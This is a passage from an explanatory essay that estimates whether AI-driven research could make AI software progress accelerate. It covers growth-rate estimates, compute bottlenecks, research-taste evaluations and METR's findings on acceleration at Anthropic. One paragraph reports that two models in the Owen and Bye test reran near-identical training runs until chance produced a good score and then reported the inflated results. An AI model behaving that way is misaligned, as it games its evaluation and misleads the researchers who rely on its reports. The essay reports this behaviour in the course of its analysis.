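| Grows with efficiency | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Stays constant | 25 years | 88 years |

The bottom row is much closer to the human case, because better ways of thinking did not quickly produce more thinkers. Better farming eventually did, but over generations. So even if problems get harder at the same rate for people and AI, AI could do in a few years what would take a fixed group of people decades. Slow human progress is compatible with an r above 1.

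An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. At an r of 1.2, the thousandfold gain takes two and a half years, and the tenth doubling still takes about two months.

The derivation also assumes that a gain in efficiency lets the chips run more AI researchers. Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to training a model, and cheaper training doesn't necessarily make the model cheaper to run. More copies aren't always useful either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on this problem need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If that is typical, the useful increase in L is smaller than the increase in A, unless the AI researchers also get better.

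### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. When both triple every year, for example, r is 1.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) have studied the historical data closely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both groups found that software progress would slow if the number of human researchers stayed constant, so b is above 0. This finding does not establish whether r is above 1. In a February 2026 essay, the research group Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

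Eth and Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume efficiency triples each year, which may be too cautious. In its essay, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If research effort triples each year, tenfold progress gives an r of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.6, so the data are consistent with either a clear slowdown or a strong acceleration.

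The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, and because models soon reach the maximum score on most benchmarks. Comparing two models can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would rise more than 200 million times in a year. Statistical estimates avoid such results but rely on strong assumptions. One assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

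Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental computation each roughly tripled every year, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, r would be only 0.7.

Evidence from human research can't narrow the range of plausible r values for AI software. If a is 1, Jones's figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find give an r of 5 for computer chips and one third for the whole US economy, and all the plausible values for AI software lie between these two.

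### Progress that came from more chips or better data

Dividing efficiency growth by growth in research effort attributes every efficiency gain to researchers. Some gains may have had other causes, and this matters a great deal when the supply of chips is fixed.

An alternative cause of rising efficiency is the growth of training runs. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A developer who kept enlarging its training runs would therefore have seen efficiency rise without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress they studied to the switch to Transformers and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

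The study estimated that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 for small runs and 0.8 for the largest. Both values are below 1, so progress would fade. The result for large runs is shaky because it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³. The study also didn't test gains from better data or from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

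Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a fixed amount of computation could stop progress. Let capability be the training computation T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. They also give a good reason to doubt that AI progress would stop this way. Developers have mostly looked for methods that work well in large training runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If they had expected a fixed number of chips, they would have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. People, who could not enlarge their brains, likewise looked for methods that work with a small working memory, such as written multiplication.

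Better data is the other possible explanation for the efficiency gains. Epoch AI's essay notes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs don't differ nearly that much. Developers now filter their training text carefully and pay companies to produce more of it. They also use large models to train small ones, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation.

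That figure leaves out the computation that went into the teacher. Distillation resembles schooling, which passes on in a few years what took centuries to discover. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't by itself improve the best model. With a fixed set of chips, the teacher and the student also have to share the available computation. Other ways of improving the data may work well without more chips, such as having AI systems write better practice problems for other AI systems.

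### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers who think faster still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Small experiments need little computation, but an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one.

The effect on r depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that research effort combines labour and experimental computation, and that labour has a weight of s between 0 and 1:

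effort = L^s × E^(1 − s)

If the chips are fixed, experiments (E) stay constant while labour (L) rises with A. Growth then accelerates only if r × s is above 1. With equal weights, s is 0.5 and r has to be above 2, so an r of 1.2 would no longer be enough. If experiments and labour can hardly replace each other, the condition for acceleration is even stricter.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily computation can replace research labour by looking at whether laboratories shifted between staff and computation when their relative prices changed. A company that buys many more chips when chips get cheaper can presumably replace some labour with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The best remedy they suggest is an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computation.

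Researchers can work around the shortage in two ways. More efficient training reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. A good researcher also needs fewer experiments, but the formula above does not include this skill.

### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure how much more research gets done when models become more capable, so they don't need to count AI researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

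Their condition for acceleration multiplies r by how much research effort each point of capability adds and by how much capability each gain in efficiency adds. They set r at 1, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The index rises by about 4.5 points when training computation doubles, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. To keep the pace from fading, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

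The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. It also covers only human work, so the gain in total research effort would be even smaller. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. Models that could barely write a working program added almost nothing to research, even when they were much better than their predecessors.

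The threshold itself is no more certain than r. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year and varies only the speed of software progress:

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, 9% per point would already be enough for acceleration. But in the same essay, the author considers an explosion less likely than before, because so much of the measured progress may have required larger training runs. The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

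### How well AI chooses experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, a skill that the formula for effort leaves out. They gave 20 models eight research problems, such as choosing the best training text from a large collection. The model being tested described each experiment in words, a separate AI system wrote the code and ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

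They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts.

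This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models therefore reach a good solution much sooner, but the best solution they find within 40 hours is improving no faster than before.

The problems also suited AI because each came with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a small improvement was only luck.

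None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new component.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly. It gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training method, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and both reported the inflated results. One human invention is a small sample, and AI agents have since made real discoveries in mathematics, such as the proof about fluid flow. Still, false successes take up researchers' time and weaken the loop.

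Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Each point on the capabilities index makes experimental computation about 15% more productive. It also makes AI researchers better, which is worth perhaps 15% to 30% more of them. The total gain is the average of these effects, weighted by how much of the research budget goes to each. Taking 25% for the second effect gives

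- 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20% if experiments and AI researchers each take half the budget,
- ⅓ × 15% + ⅓ × 25% + ⅓ × 0% ≈ 13% if human researchers take a third.

With the threshold at 15%, progress sustains itself in the first case and fades in the second, so a fully automated laboratory might accelerate while one that still relies on people would not. This assumes that a trend from small, well-scored problems also holds for the largest experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation an extrapolation, not a forecast.

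### A twofold acceleration at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which examined in October 2026 how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

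Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

To double overall progress, AI must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

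1. Capability depends on both software and training computation. If only software progress sped up, it must now be two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments didn't speed up, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace may now require about tenfold productivity.

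Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, close to this estimate. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The new figure also roughly updates the calibration. TasteVal's trends imply that leading models gain about 1.5 points on the capabilities index per month, or nine points between April and October 2026. If productivity rose from fourfold to twelvefold in that time, it grew by about 12% per point, up from 9%. But if labour is only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, total effort grew by about 6% per point. The feedback is therefore probably getting stronger, but whether it has crossed the threshold still depends on r and on how much experiments matter.

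A doubled pace doesn't settle whether progress sustains itself, because Burtsev shows that progress can be fast without doing so. Anthropic was also free to use more chips during the year. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising while the supply of computation grows no faster than before.

### Ceilings, narrow gains and bottlenecks

An estimate of r describes the period it comes from, so it can't show whether progress will later reach a limit. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left to the limit of current methods. If self-improvement starts with a reproduction number of 2.5, that number falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and to 0.5 once AI has covered 80% of the distance. The effect of an extra improvement would grow at first and fade later, even though the strength of the feedback never changed.

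New methods can raise the limits of human performance, as they did for Steve Faloon and, after decades, for professional Go players. A slowdown in AI software progress would therefore be weak evidence that the chips could do no more. For a few skills, researchers can measure the ceiling directly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments, and reran some of the experiments to measure how much the results varied by chance. This variation sets a minimum error for any forecaster, and models had already covered about half the distance from a naive guess to that limit.

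The estimates also treat capability as a single quantity, although AI may improve mainly at tasks with clearly measurable results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the self-improvement loop requires only the abilities used to improve algorithms. Those abilities could improve at an accelerating rate while AI's other abilities improved, and the economy grew, much more slowly.

Recent tests fit that concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in skills that matter for AI research. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared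 the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models often chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Training such judgement is difficult because even experts disagree. Anthropic built a test from pairs of AI safety proposals and estimated that researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

AI skills have transferred better than gains from brain training did, but the brain-training results are still a good reason to measure research judgement separately instead of inferring it from rising benchmark scores.

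Finally, treating r as constant assumes that no single part of the work becomes the limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computation. If AI makes one a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other, total computation falls by only about half. Engelbart's tools had the same problem, but his team could only guess what share of the work the tools would speed up. AI companies can measure that share, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.
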